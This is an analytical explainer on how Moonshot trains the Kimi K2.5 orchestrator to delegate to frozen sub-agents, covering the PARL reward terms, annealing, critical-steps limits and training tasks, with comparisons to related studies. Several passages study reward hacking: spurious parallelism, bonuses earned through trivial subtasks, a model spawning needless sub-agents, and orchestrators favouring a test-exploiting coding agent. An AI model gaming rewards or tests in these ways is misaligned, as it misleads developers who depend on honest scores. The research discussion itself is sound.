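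Moonshot can change how many copies of the model serve the orchestrators and how many serve the sub-agents. Most of the demand is for sub-agents when many orchestrators have just handed out work, but the orchestrators need more capacity when they write their final answers. A fixed division would leave some of the hardware idle in one case or the other.

The system also passes tokens between its parts without converting them to text and back. The same text can sometimes be divided into tokens in more than one way, so conversion could change the tokens, and ρ makes sense only if the trained model evaluates the exact tokens that the earlier model generated. The software records each token's probability when it is generated, and Moonshot uses these probabilities to correct for differences between its generation and training software.

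### What the sub-agents never learn

In the company table, one sub-agent might report 1998 as a founding year without mentioning that the company had been trading since 1971. If the grader marks the answer wrong, PARL can train the orchestrator to ask for alternative dates next time, but it can't train the sub-agent to mention them unasked. Any improvement in how the agents work together therefore has to come from how the orchestrator writes the assignment or handles the report.

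Xu and colleagues' results give some idea of how much performance might be lost by freezing the sub-agents. After training, they tested all four combinations of the trained and original models as lead agent and sub-agents on WideSearch, a benchmark that asks for large tables. Using the trained model in only one role improved the item score, which measures individual table entries, by about the same amount whichever role it was. Using it in both roles gave the best result, 40.0 per cent, compared with 31.2 per cent for the original model in both. Trained sub-agents helped more than a trained lead agent when the test required whole rows to be correct.

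So better sub-agents and better delegation contributed about equally to the improvement. However, the original model was small and had no training on these tasks, so its sub-agents had a lot of room to improve at searching. K2.5's sub-agents should already have much of this skill, so Moonshot is probably giving up less by freezing them than the experiment suggests.

The orchestrator may also adapt too closely to the sub-agents it trains with. Those are frozen checkpoints, but in Moonshot's tests the sub-agents are copies of the finished K2.5. These copies may search better than the checkpoints, write longer reports, or misunderstand different instructions from the ones the checkpoints misunderstood. Wu and colleagues criticise K2.5's design for this mismatch. Training the orchestrator also changes weights that the finished model uses as a sub-agent, but PARL doesn't train the model on its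 performance in that role.

Moonshot's published scores come from the finished model in both roles, so they already include the effects of this change. They show that the system still works despite the mismatch, but they don't measure how much better a matched pair would do.

There is some evidence that an orchestrator trained with frozen workers can adapt to others. Liu and colleagues found that what their orchestrator learned carried over to sets of agents not used in training. But their orchestrator receives a profile of each worker's abilities, cost and tools, which gives it some information about new workers. K2.5's two delegation tools include no such profiles, so its orchestrator would have to infer any change from the workers' reports.

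### Frozen and jointly trained sub-agents compared

Before PARL, researchers had trained both the process that delegates work and the processes that carry it out. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) used a 228-million-parameter model to solve Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. A parent process could start several child processes, each exploring some of the possible calculations, and the researchers trained the parent and children together with reinforcement learning. With a context window of about 4,000 tokens, the model solved 83.4 per cent of the puzzles, against 60.0 per cent for one that searched in a single sequence.

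Credit assignment is easier in Countdown than in web research. A child returns a calculation that reaches the target or reports no solution, and simple arithmetic can check the result. Pan and colleagues also didn't test frozen children, so their result supports training models to work in parallel but doesn't show which parts of the system need training. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) trains nothing. It lets existing models run in parallel and read one another's work as they write.

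Two months before K2.5 came out, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared frozen and trained sub-agents in *Multi-Agent Deep Research*. They used separate 30-billion-parameter models for the main agent and the sub-agent, and first trained both on simple problems to produce answers in the right format. On harder problems, they either continued training both models or froze the sub-agent and trained only the main agent.

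Training both agents gave better results than freezing the sub-agent on all three benchmarks, which tested general assistance, deep search and finding information on websites. Hong and colleagues averaged each result over three test runs and showed the difference throughout training, but only as curves. On the training problems, the system with the frozen sub-agent still earned higher rewards than a single agent trained alone.

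The sub-agent had its own reward, which was meant to address credit assignment. Half of this reward depended on another model's assessment of how well the sub-agent had done its part, 40 per cent on whether the main agent's answer was correct, and 10 per cent on format. A sub-agent that did its part well could therefore receive some reward even when the run failed.

The frozen sub-agent in this comparison had trained only on the simple problems, while the trained one also practised difficult searches. Some of the advantage may come from that extra practice rather than from the two models learning to cooperate. Moonshot's frozen checkpoints were probably much more capable than this frozen sub-agent to begin with.

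Wu and colleagues ran a closer test in November 2026. They began with a model that had learned to delegate by imitating examples, then used the same training questions for three kinds of reinforcement learning. One froze the sub-agents, one trained all the agents with a shared reward, and one also graded each sub-agent's report. Their results on BrowseComp, the test of hard-to-find facts, were:

| Training after imitation | Correct answers | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Critical steps per question |
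|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.50% | 27.11% | 12.89% | 403 |
| Main agent only, sub-agents frozen | 70.39% | 27.42% | 11.21% | 422 |
| All agents, shared reward | 71.00% | 21.15% | 13.84% | 323 |
| All agents, graded reports | 73.49% | 31.52% | 9.87% | 244 |

Critical steps measure the longest chain of work that the agents had to do in sequence. A separate model classified the reports as helpful or harmful.

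The results support Moonshot's concern about credit assignment. Training with the shared reward made helpful reports rarer and harmful ones slightly more common, whereas freezing the sub-agents left the share of helpful reports almost unchanged. But freezing them didn't produce better answers. It scored 0.61 points lower than the shared reward, a difference too small to mean much because each score on the 1,266-question test has a sampling error of about 1.3 points. Both methods scored below the model without reinforcement learning.

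Grading the reports gave the best results in every column. A helpful report could no longer count against its sub-agent when the run failed, and a harmful one could no longer earn credit when the run succeeded. Reports that the grader labelled neutral kept the shared reward. In the cricket run with the mistake about Karachi, this would protect the four sub-agents that had correctly ruled out their matches, provided the grader labelled their reports helpful.

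The lead in accuracy from graded reports is less secure than it looks in the table. It is 2.49 points over the shared reward, less than twice the sampling error of either score. The training run with graded reports also lasted 60 recorded updates, compared with 34 for the shared reward and 35 for the frozen sub-agents. After 30 updates, the two jointly trained systems were almost level on the training questions, at about 55 per cent correct, and the frozen one was at 50 per cent, though it had also started lower. At that point, grading had mainly shortened the critical path.

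*JHiMA-WebRL* (2026) reports a similar result with the roles reversed. In its system for web tasks, one model divides up the work and another carries it out. Freezing the first and training the second gave an average success rate of 33.4 per cent, compared with 35.1 per cent without reinforcement learning and 37.2 per cent when both were trained together.

None of these experiments tests PARL as a whole. Wu and colleagues' frozen version rewarded only correct answers, without PARL's extra rewards for delegation or its limit on critical steps, so the longer chains of work they found don't mean that K2.5 has the same problem. Moonshot hasn't published a comparison between PARL and a jointly trained K2.5. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 84 works on training groups of agents and related subjects, still calls Kimi's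 system the clearest public example of trained orchestration.

Wu and colleagues give the grader the correct answer to the original question, along with the sub-agent's assignment, its report and the evidence it found. This works for questions with a single correct answer, such as a cricket score. A product plan or a long piece of writing has no such answer, so a developer would need another way to judge the sub-agents' work before training them like this.

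## The three-part reward

PARL doesn't train the sub-agents, but for part of the training it rewards the orchestrator for using them. Moonshot scores each attempt y at a task x with the formula

r_PARL(x, y) = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf(x, y)

The last term, r_perf, rewards the result. The orchestrator also earns r_parallel for creating sub-agents and r_finish when they complete their work. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much these two rewards count, and Moonshot lowers both weights to zero during training. The total is the r in the training objective, which compares each attempt's reward with its group's average.

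### What each term rewards

Moonshot scores r_perf as it does other rewards, using rules for checkable answers and a grading model for open-ended work. According to the technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, the grading models give fine-grained scores for qualities such as helpfulness, level of detail and how strictly the answer follows instructions. Moonshot also uses them alongside rule-based checks for search agents, so even a factual task may get a score that combines both. It hasn't published what mix of the two it uses for PARL's own tasks.

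With r_perf alone, the orchestrator might never learn to delegate. An untrained orchestrator may write vague assignments and merge the reports badly, so an attempt with ten sub-agents can easily score lower than one where it works alone. Training would then make delegation less likely before the orchestrator had learned to do it well. Moonshot calls this serial collapse and describes it as a local optimum, where small changes to the strategy don't help even though a very different strategy would. The r_parallel term rewards early attempts at delegation, even clumsy ones, so that the orchestrator keeps making them.

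But an orchestrator can also earn r_parallel by starting a hundred sub-agents that do nothing useful. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way the designers didn't intend. The r_finish term rewards completed subtasks, so an orchestrator earns little from it if most of its sub-agents run out of steps.

A less obvious kind of false parallelism is running steps at the same time when they have to be done in order. *ParaAgent* (2026), which trains a model to make several tool calls at once, includes a reward for respecting the order in which tools depend on one another. Removing it lowered success by 5.10 and 6.00 points on two benchmarks. The model took fewer turns, apparently because it made some calls before their inputs were ready. In a swarm, this would be like asking one sub-agent to find a company's founder and,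 at the same time, asking another to find out where the founder studied. The second sub-agent couldn't do its job, and r_finish should be lower as a result, provided it measures whether sub-agents succeed and not just whether they stop.

Moonshot AI describes serial collapse in two slightly different ways. In the technical report, the orchestrator works alone, while on the help page it hands the whole job to one sub-agent. A bonus for creating any sub-agent would discourage the first behaviour but reward the second, so r_parallel presumably depends on how many sub-agents there are or how many run at once.

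In the survey of multi-agent training, Zhang interprets r_parallel as a reward for speed-up over a serial baseline. It probably just rewards creating sub-agents, since Moonshot calls it an "instantiation reward" and explains it in those terms. This also explains why Moonshot needed r_finish. A reward for speed-up would already give nothing for idle sub-agents, because they don't make a task faster.

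### Four attempts at one task

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the orchestrator makes four attempts at a table of 100 companies. r_perf is 1 if the table is correct and 0 otherwise, r_parallel is the number of sub-agents divided by the 100 allowed, and r_finish is the share of sub-agents that finish, or zero if there are none. Both weights are 0.3.

| Attempt | r_parallel | r_finish | r_perf | Reward, both λ = 0.3 | Minus mean of 0.55 | Reward, both λ = 0 | Minus mean of 0.25 |
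|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone, runs out of steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 100 pointless sub-agents, none finishes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 50 useful sub-agents, wrong final table | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 50 useful sub-agents, correct table | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.45 | +0.90 | 1 | +0.75 |

The correct table scores well above the three failures with or without the extra terms, but the terms change how training treats those failures. With both weights at 0.3, training discourages working alone more than five times as strongly as it discourages the attempt that split the task sensibly but went wrong at the end. It treats all three failures the same if both weights are zero.

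The extra terms matter most when every attempt fails. If the orchestrator works alone and fails on the fourth attempt too, the rewards are 0, 0.30, 0.45 and 0, with a mean of about 0.19. The useful swarm's reward of 0.45 is 0.26 above the mean, so training makes its choices more likely. Without the extra terms, all four rewards would be zero and the orchestrator would learn nothing from them. But the pointless swarm's reward of 0.30 is 0.11 above the mean, so training on this group would also reinforce some spurious parallelism.

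### Lowering the weights to zero

The same bonuses become a problem once the orchestrator can delegate. Suppose r_perf now gives partial credit for the share of correct entries in a table. The orchestrator gets 80 per cent right working alone, and 50 per cent right with fifty sub-agents that all finish. With both weights at 0.3, the swarm earns 0.95 and the single agent 0.80. If both weights are below 0.2, the single agent earns more. If both tables were perfect and the weights were 0.3, the swarm would earn 1.45 and the single agent 1, so training would favour using fifty sub-agents for a job that one agent could do.

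Moonshot therefore anneals, or gradually lowers, the weights. Its release post, also called *Kimi K2.5*, describes this as encouraging parallelism early on and then shifting the focus to task success. The orchestrator may go back to working alone if the weights fall too soon, though Zhang thinks this is less likely with a gradual reduction than with a sudden one. Keeping the weights high for too long gives the orchestrator more practice at collecting bonuses. Zhang found no theory of how to set such a schedule, and suggests basing it on a measurable sign that the orchestrator has learned enough rather than on the number of training steps.

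Annealing removes the incentive to delegate too much but adds no incentive to delegate less. If a single agent and a swarm both produce the correct table, both now earn a reward of 1, so the reward doesn't favour the one that uses less compute. Moonshot's reinforcement learning does include a reward for using fewer tokens. If that reward applies here and counts only the orchestrator's text, it could even favour delegation, because sub-agents write much of the text.

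An orchestrator that has learned to delegate almost every time may also stop finding out what happens when it works alone. Zhang points out that a successful run with sub-agents can't show whether the orchestrator would have succeeded without them. Moonshot's method partly addresses this by comparing several attempts at the same task, but the comparison only helps if at least one attempt is solo. If the orchestrator delegates 99 per cent of the time, a group of eight attempts has less than an 8 per cent chance of including a solo one. The bonuses could therefore create a habit of delegating that continues after they are removed.

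### Delegating without a bonus

On a task that one agent can't finish within its step limit, delegation still earns more from r_perf alone. Moonshot designed many of PARL's training tasks this way and also limits the critical steps. So there is reason to expect parallel work to continue after the weights reach zero, at least on large tasks.

Outside experiments give this some support. In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) trained small models that can start copies of themselves, which can start further copies. Each agent's reward is its own success plus a bonus, weighted by λ, for the share of its immediate sub-agents that succeed. On two of their three benchmarks, they set λ to zero from the start, and the models still learned when to work in parallel. In a crafting game where many ingredients can be made independently, 83.9 per cent of the calls to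 sub-agents ran in parallel, compared with 1.6 per cent on research questions where each clue depends on the one before.

These models had a better start than an orchestrator in serial collapse. In the crafting game, the untrained model could already solve a few tasks by delegating, which is why Gandhi and colleagues left the bonus out. They also trained the sub-agents and scored each one on its own subtask. So their results suggest that a model can keep delegating without a bonus once it has begun, but not that it would always discover delegation.

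On the third benchmark, which asks questions about very long transcripts of Dungeons & Dragons games, they set λ to 0.4 to get delegation started. Between about steps 40 and 80 of training, the main agent learned to print the whole transcript into its context window, which was too small to hold it. It then went back to dividing the text among sub-agents. This looks like a short serial collapse despite the bonus, and it ended on a task that the main agent couldn't do alone.

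Parallel work can also improve the answer, which would raise r_perf. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), the ParaManager orchestrator averaged 70.48 on benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and coding, compared with 66.48 when restricted to serial execution. The paper's explanation is that parallel calls let the orchestrator check answers against each other. But ParaManager can call several different models, and restricting it to one model lowered its average even more, by 4.94 points. K2.5's sub-agents are all the same model, so it may gain less from this kind of checking.

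### The training curves

Moonshot has published two curves from PARL training, which plot accuracy and average parallelism against the compute used for reinforcement learning. Both rise steadily. This is consistent with an orchestrator that delegates more because delegation helps, but other explanations also fit.

While r_parallel has any weight, training pushes the number of sub-agents up whether or not they are useful. Accuracy could rise at the same time because the orchestrator is getting better at searching, writing assignments or merging reports, or because Moonshot replaces the small sub-agents with larger ones partway through. To separate these effects, Moonshot could train another orchestrator with a fixed number of sub-agents and see how much of the improvement remains.

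Moonshot also hasn't marked where on the curves the weights reach zero. If parallelism kept rising after that point, the bonus couldn't be the direct cause of the later rise. Without knowing the point, we can't rule out that most of the increase happened while the orchestrator was earning extra reward for it.

Moonshot describes the first curve as training accuracy in the technical report's caption but as reward in the release post's. Total reward, unlike accuracy, could rise just because the orchestrator creates more sub-agents. The graph is titled "Training Accuracy", so that is probably the right label.

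An average also doesn't show how the orchestrator treats different tasks. An average of twenty sub-agents could mean twenty on every task, or a hundred on one task in five and none on the rest. Only the second would suggest that the orchestrator had learned when to delegate. Gandhi and colleagues report more informative figures, with the two kinds of task separated, although each figure comes from a model trained only on that kind.

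### Earning reward with trivial subtasks

With the definitions in the example, an orchestrator could earn r_finish without doing anything useful. It could ask each of 100 sub-agents to confirm the spelling of one company's name. All of them would finish, so even if the orchestrator left the table blank, it would earn 0.3 from each extra term, or 0.60 in total. The useful swarm with the wrong final table earned only 0.45. If the other two attempts in the group were solo failures, training would favour the spelling checks over the useful swarm. The limit on critical steps would do little to stop this, since 100 one-step jobs running at once add only two critical steps.

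Gandhi and colleagues saw a model learn very similar behavior. In a separate experiment on the crafting game, with λ at 0.4, they compared a bonus for the *number* of successful sub-agents with a bonus for the *share* that succeeded. If five out of ten succeed, the first bonus adds 2 points and the second adds 0.2, while solving the task adds 1. With the first bonus, the model started more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Each training step took longer, and after step 40 the success rate fell sharply. Training stayed stable with the second bonus.

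Moonshot calls r_finish a "finish rate", which suggests the safer version. A rate alone doesn't reward an orchestrator for adding sub-agents, but r_parallel does, so the two terms together could bring back some of the incentive that caused trouble in the crafting game. Capping r_parallel, as in the example, would limit the damage, which should also shrink as the weights fall.

A stricter check on whether subtasks succeed wouldn't solve this problem. The crafting game can check exactly whether a sub-agent has made the item it was asked for, and unnecessary subtasks still earned the bonus because the sub-agents completed them. Moonshot would need to judge whether each subtask was worth assigning, which is harder.

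It also isn't clear how Moonshot determines whether a K2.5 sub-agent has finished. Moonshot writes of "successful completion", but Zhang interprets r_finish as a reward for sub-agents reaching the end of their runs. Under Zhang's interpretation, the software could count a sub-agent as finished whenever it returns its message before running out of steps, even if it answered "not found" for all ten of its companies. If success is required, another model could compare the report with the assignment. Moonshot's training software supports such judges, but it would have to run one for every sub-agent, and a judge that sees only the report could accept a confident guess.

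*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* gives a related warning.

In that 2026 paper, an orchestrator assigned each task to one of four coding agents after seeing their earlier work and which tests they had passed. One of the four had learned to exploit the tests, and several orchestrators chose it more often than they chose an otherwise identical agent that hadn't. K2.5's orchestrator can't choose between different models, but it does choose how to word its assignments. If r_finish rewarded reports that only looked complete, training could favour the wording that produced them.

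One defence is to give the extra rewards only when the final result is good. *ParaAgent* uses a gate to withhold positive planning rewards depending on the outcome, and removing the gate caused the largest drop of any change on one of its two benchmarks. Without it, the model could get reward for plans that were consistent but left out tools the task required. A strict gate in PARL would reduce the rewards for both the spelling checks and the useful swarm with the wrong table to zero. The orchestrator would then again learn nothing from a group in which every attempt failed. Moonshot's formula has no gate, so the extra rewards can still guide the orchestrator early in training when attempts fail, but the formula depends on annealing to remove the bad incentives later.

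Annealing doesn't protect r_perf from reward hacking, because r_perf stays at full strength to the end. Zhang lists several other forms of reward hacking in multi-agent training, including padding messages to please a judge and making redundant tool calls when each successful call earns a reward. Zhang also lists the risk that a grader and a model from the same family drift together, so that the grades stop being informative. This drift could affect PARL on open-ended tasks, since Moonshot's graders extend a method in which K2 assessed its own answers. Moonshot uses several alternative grading rubrics to make the scores harder to exploit.

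### What Moonshot hasn't published

Moonshot hasn't published the exact definitions of r_parallel and r_finish, the starting values of λ₁ and λ₂, or the schedule for lowering them, so anyone trying to reproduce the reward would have to guess. Small differences in the definitions could change which behavior is rewarded. For example, if r_finish were 1 instead of 0 when there are no sub-agents, the solo failure in the table would earn 0.30, as much as the pointless swarm.

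Moonshot hasn't published a training run with any of the terms removed. A run without r_parallel would show whether serial collapse happens on these tasks or whether the tasks and step limits are enough to prevent it. A run without r_finish would show how much spurious parallelism that term prevents. For now, the evidence for both terms is Moonshot's description of the failures and the training curves from the complete system.

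Accuracy alone might not show what a reward term does. *E³-ORCH*, which also trains only the orchestrator, tests its method without the reward for keeping costs down. Removing that reward reduced task performance less than removing any other part of the method, but it increased token use by 24 to 82 per cent. A similar test of PARL would need to measure the number of sub-agents and their total work as well as the score, because an orchestrator could get the same answers while starting far more sub-agents than it needed.

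## Critical steps and the tasks used in training

The bonuses for delegation disappear during training, but two other parts of PARL still encourage parallel work. Moonshot limits the length of each attempt with a measure that leaves out overlapping work, and it trains the orchestrator on tasks that one agent would struggle to finish.

Moonshot calls the measure critical steps. In the technical report, *Kimi K2.5*, the length of each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent it starts, and the total for the attempt is

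critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main(t) + maxᵢ S_sub,i(t) )

Here S_main(t) is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, normally one, and S_sub,i(t) is the number taken by the i-th sub-agent it starts in that stage. If it starts none, the second term is zero, so every step of an agent working alone is critical. When several sub-agents run in parallel, the stage's total includes the orchestrator's steps and only those of the sub-agent that takes the most.

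The idea comes from project scheduling, where engineers began using it in the late 1950s. They draw a graph of jobs, with an arrow from each job to any job that needs its result. The chain that takes longest is the critical path, and the project takes at least as long as that chain, however many people work on it. If potatoes take 20 minutes, fish takes 8 and serving takes 2, dinner takes at least 22 minutes. A second cook can fry the fish while the potatoes boil, but frying it faster doesn't make dinner ready any sooner. Moonshot's release post, also called *Kimi K2.5*, applies this to sub-agents: "spawning more subtasks only helps if it shortens the critical path."

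### A hundred lookups

Suppose each of 100 company lookups takes five steps, and a swarm needs one more step to launch its sub-agents and another to merge their reports.

| How the orchestrator does the work | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, lookups only | 100 × 5 = 500 | 500 |
| Ten sub-agents with 10 lookups each | 1 + 50 + 1 = 52 | 502 |
| A hundred sub-agents with one lookup each | 1 + 5 + 1 = 7 | 502 |
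| Ten sub-agents, one with 28 lookups and nine with 8 | 1 + 140 + 1 = 142 | 502 |

The first ten sub-agents save 448 critical steps, and the next ninety save only 45 more. Dividing the work badly can add more than 45 steps. In the last row, nine sub-agents finish after 40 steps and the orchestrator waits another 100 for the tenth. On average, fewer than four of the ten are working at any time. Five sub-agents with equal shares would finish sooner, in 102 critical steps.

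The orchestrator has to divide the work before it knows how long each part will take. Equal numbers of companies may not mean equal numbers of steps, because one company may have changed its name or published its accounts only as scanned pages. Suppose each lookup has a 2 per cent chance of taking 30 steps instead of five. The chance that at least one of the hundred is slow is then 87 per cent. A single slow lookup raises the total from 52 to 77 with ten sub-agents, and from 7 to 32 with a hundred. The larger swarm is still faster, but by about 2.4 times instead of more than seven. With the published tools, the orchestrator also cannot move unfinished companies from a slow sub-agent to an idle one.

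These sums count a group launch as one step, following Moonshot's statement that S_main is typically one. But each sub-agent needs its own `assign_task` call. If every call counted as a step, ten sub-agents would need 10 + 50 + 1 = 61 critical steps and a hundred would need 100 + 5 + 1 = 106. The larger swarm would then be slower, so anyone rebuilding the training method needs to count launches correctly.

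### A chain of twenty lookups

Now suppose the task is a chain of 20 lookups, each needing the answer to the one before. At five steps each, a single agent needs 100 steps. An orchestrator that gives each lookup to a new sub-agent has to run them one after another, each taking one step to launch and five to search, for a total of 120. Giving the whole chain to one sub-agent takes 102 steps, including the launch and a final step. Starting all 20 sub-agents at once would leave 19 of them without the information they need.

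Many tasks are a mixture. If 20 of the 100 company lookups form a chain and the other 80 are independent, the chain takes 100 steps on its own. Ten sub-agents can finish everything in 102 critical steps, with one following the chain while the other nine share the rest. Ninety more sub-agents wouldn't lower the total at all. For a single round with n sub-agents, W steps of work to share and a longest chain of D steps, the minimum is roughly

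2 + max(W/n, D)

Adding sub-agents lowers W/n but leaves D unchanged. Once W/n falls below D, the only way to go faster is to find a plan with a shorter chain.

The way the orchestrator divides the work into stages can also create unnecessary delays. Suppose two companies each need a search followed by a check. The first company takes 10 steps to search and 40 to check, and the second takes 40 and 10. If the orchestrator runs both searches in one stage and both checks in the next, the longest branch in each stage is 40 steps, and the total is 83, including two launches and a merge. If one sub-agent handles each company from start to finish, the total is 52. The measure includes the delay in the first plan because the orchestrator has to wait for both searches to finish before it can start either check.

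*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models as orchestrators and found that more parallel work didn't reliably save more time. K2.5 had the highest average number of sub-agents running at once, but its speedup (the time the same work would take in sequence divided by the actual time) was no better than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, which ran slightly fewer. Gemini 3 Flash had the largest speedup with only a moderate number. The paper attributes such differences to unnecessary waiting, repeated work and how well the orchestrator arranges the parallel parts. The benchmark used sub-agents from a shared pool of other models and didn't let the orchestrator use tools itself, so it didn't test Moonshot's own swarm.

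### What critical steps leave out

Work outside the longest branch doesn't add to the critical steps. Suppose the orchestrator starts ten useful sub-agents with 50 steps each, then adds ninety of the same length that repeat the same searches. The critical steps stay at 52, while total steps rise from 502 to 5,002, increasing token use and therefore cost. The limit gives the orchestrator a reason to keep the slowest sub-agent's job short, but no reason to let the others stop early. More generally, Zhang found no method in the surveyed work that explicitly trains a group of agents to decide when to stop.

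The critical-steps formula also treats all steps as equally long. A sub-agent that runs 50 searches at two seconds each finishes in 100 seconds, while one that takes 20 steps of 30 seconds each, perhaps because it runs slow programs or reasons at length between calls, needs 600 seconds. The formula counts the first as slower because it takes more steps. *LAMaS* (2026), which describes another system for training an orchestrator to work quickly, avoids this by measuring the critical path in execution time.

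Moonshot may have had good reason to count steps rather than measure elapsed time. Elapsed time, unlike a step count, depends on how busy the machines are. During training, many attempts compete for the same machines, and the software can pause a long attempt and resume it later. An orchestrator scored on elapsed time could therefore lose reward for delays it didn't cause.

But the same queues make a user wait longer. If the servers can run only 20 of the hundred sub-agents at a time, the five-step lookups run in five batches and the user waits for the equivalent of 27 steps, although the formula still gives 7. Staggered starts like Kimi Code's also add to the wait, and the formula doesn't include them either.

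The orchestrator's reading and writing also take time. Suppose it writes 50 tokens a second, needs 100 tokens for each assignment, and every sub-agent step takes ten seconds. Ten assignments take 20 seconds to write and the searches take 500, for a total of 520 seconds before merging. A hundred assignments take 200 seconds to write and the searches take 50, for a total of 250. The larger swarm is about twice as fast, although it takes less than a seventh as many critical steps. Merging adds to both totals, but it counts as one step whether the orchestrator pastes together ten short reports or spends several minutes resolving contradictions among a hundred long ones.

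Moonshot uses critical steps and elapsed time almost interchangeably when it reports its results. The release post gives a reduction of 3 to 4.5 times in critical steps on wide searches and describes this as "translating to" a reduction of up to 4.5 times in elapsed time. This is plausible if the steps take similar amounts of time and the servers have spare capacity, but the formula for critical steps doesn't guarantee it.

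### A cap or a penalty

The Kimi Team writes of "constraining training and evaluation using critical steps rather than total steps", but doesn't specify whether training stops an attempt at a fixed limit or subtracts from the reward for each critical step. It also doesn't give a number for such a limit or penalty.

Capping critical steps and penalizing each one would have different effects on training. Suppose four attempts would all produce a correct table, with 500, 142, 52 and 7 critical steps. With a cap of 100 and no credit for unfinished work, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, so training would discourage the first two attempts and treat the other two equally. With a penalty of 0.001 per critical step, the rewards are 0.500, 0.858, 0.948 and 0.993. The hundred-agent attempt, with 7 steps, then gets the highest reward. Training would also slightly reinforce the badly balanced attempt, with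 142 steps, because its reward is just above the average of 0.825.

Moonshot's wording gives some support both to reading critical steps as a cap and to reading them as a quantity to minimise. It calls them a "resource constraint", and the release post describes a bottleneck that makes working in sequence impractical. Both suggest a cap, as does the published reward formula, which has no term for critical steps. But the technical report describes the orchestrator as learning to minimise elapsed time, and a cap alone would not reward it for reducing critical steps further once it was under the limit.

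The limits in Moonshot's tests are hard ones, but they apply to each agent separately:

| Test | Orchestrator's limit | Each sub-agent's limit |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 15 steps | 100 steps |
| WideSearch | 100 steps | 100 steps |
| Moonshot's in-house swarm test | 100 steps | 50 steps |

Under the WideSearch limits, an orchestrator working alone could complete only 20 of the 100 five-step lookups. Ten sub-agents with equal shares would finish with steps to spare. In the badly balanced swarm, the sub-agent with 28 lookups would run out of steps after 20 lookups and leave eight companies blank. The limits still allow very long attempts. If an orchestrator started a new group at each of its 100 steps and one sub-agent in every group used its full allowance, the total would reach 10,100 critical steps.

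The BrowseComp limit of fifteen steps would cover only three of the lookups in the company example, so the orchestrator can do very little of the research itself. Since it has almost no alternative to delegating, its delegation in that test is weak evidence of whether it can judge when to delegate.

Moonshot does publish its budget rule for tokens, which alternates between two phases of training. In one phase, if the model's average accuracy on a problem is already high enough, a response over the token budget earns no reward. In the other, the model can write up to the normal maximum. Moonshot alternates the phases because models trained under a rigid budget tended to keep their reasoning short even when they later had more room. An orchestrator trained under a rigid cap on critical steps might similarly skip a useful second round of checks, even when the user would gladly wait. Moonshot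 doesn't mention alternating phases for critical steps.

*Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), also about LAMaS, is more explicit about the trade-off between speed and accuracy. It trains the orchestrator to be as fast as possible while meeting a minimum accuracy. Lagrangian relaxation turns this minimum into a weighted penalty in the training objective. Training also directs the penalty for slowness at the agents on the critical path, since speeding up the others wouldn't make the answer arrive sooner.

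### Tasks that exhaust a single agent

A limit on steps encourages delegation only if the tasks are large enough to reach it. Moonshot therefore wrote synthetic prompts (tasks made for training rather than collected from users) that are hard to finish sequentially within a fixed number of reasoning steps and tool calls. The technical report describes four kinds of prompts but gives no examples.

**Wide search** tasks require information from many independent sources, as in the company table. They are the easiest kind of task to divide, and each item can go to its own sub-agent.

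**Deep search with late merging** involves several lines of reasoning that the orchestrator can combine only when they are finished. The earlier question about a 1980s cricket match would be an example. If checking each of five candidate matches takes 30 steps, one agent needs 150 steps and a swarm needs 32. A sixth sub-agent wouldn't help unless the orchestrator could divide one of the checks.

**Long-document analysis** can use up a single agent's context window as well as its steps. Moonshot AI suggests a similar use for the finished product, in which sub-agents write different sections of a 100-page literature review based on forty psychology PDFs. Dividing the reading is fairly easy, but merging the sections is harder because they must be consistent and not repeat the same studies.

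**Bulk downloading** involves collecting many files. Moonshot AI's example is collecting more than 200 essays by the programmer and investor Paul Graham from personal sites, old blogs and transcribed talks. Subagents can find most of the files independently, but the orchestrator still has to remove duplicates and identify missing files.

The training prompts never tell the model to work in parallel, so the orchestrator has to discover that a long list is a reason to split the work. If a prompt asked for fifty sub-agents, training could reward the orchestrator for following that instruction, and it might not delegate when a user left the instruction out. The orchestrator may still get a hint if training used the same `assign_task` description as Moonshot's tests, which advises launching several agents at once.

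### Tasks of other kinds

Moonshot presents PARL as a way to learn both whether and how to work in parallel, but the tasks it describes are much better suited to teaching how. If splitting the work is nearly always the right choice in training, an orchestrator can score well by always splitting. To learn when not to split, it also needs tasks like the chain of 20 lookups, where delegation wastes steps. The Kimi Team doesn't mention including any such tasks in PARL, or give the proportions of the four kinds it does describe. K2.5 also trained on ordinary single-agent tasks, but those teach it how to work alone, which isn't quite the same as learning when to do so.

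The choice matters because coordination can make results worse as well as slower. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of multi-agent system across 260 configurations, keeping the tools, prompts and computing budgets the same. On financial analysis that could be split into separate parts, a system with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than the single agent. On a planning game in which each move constrained the next, every multi-agent system scored lower than the single agent, by 39 to 70 per cent. The paper also found that adding agents tended to lower scores when a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task set.

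These losses probably overstate the danger for K2.5. Kim and colleagues had the agents share a fixed budget, so adding agents left less for each one, whereas every K2.5 sub-agent gets its own allowance of steps. Their systems also followed a set structure and couldn't decide to use a single agent, which K2.5's orchestrator can do. On Kimi.com, the user has already made part of that decision by choosing Agent Swarm over the ordinary Agent mode. But the planning result shows how much always splitting the work could hurt performance on the wrong task.

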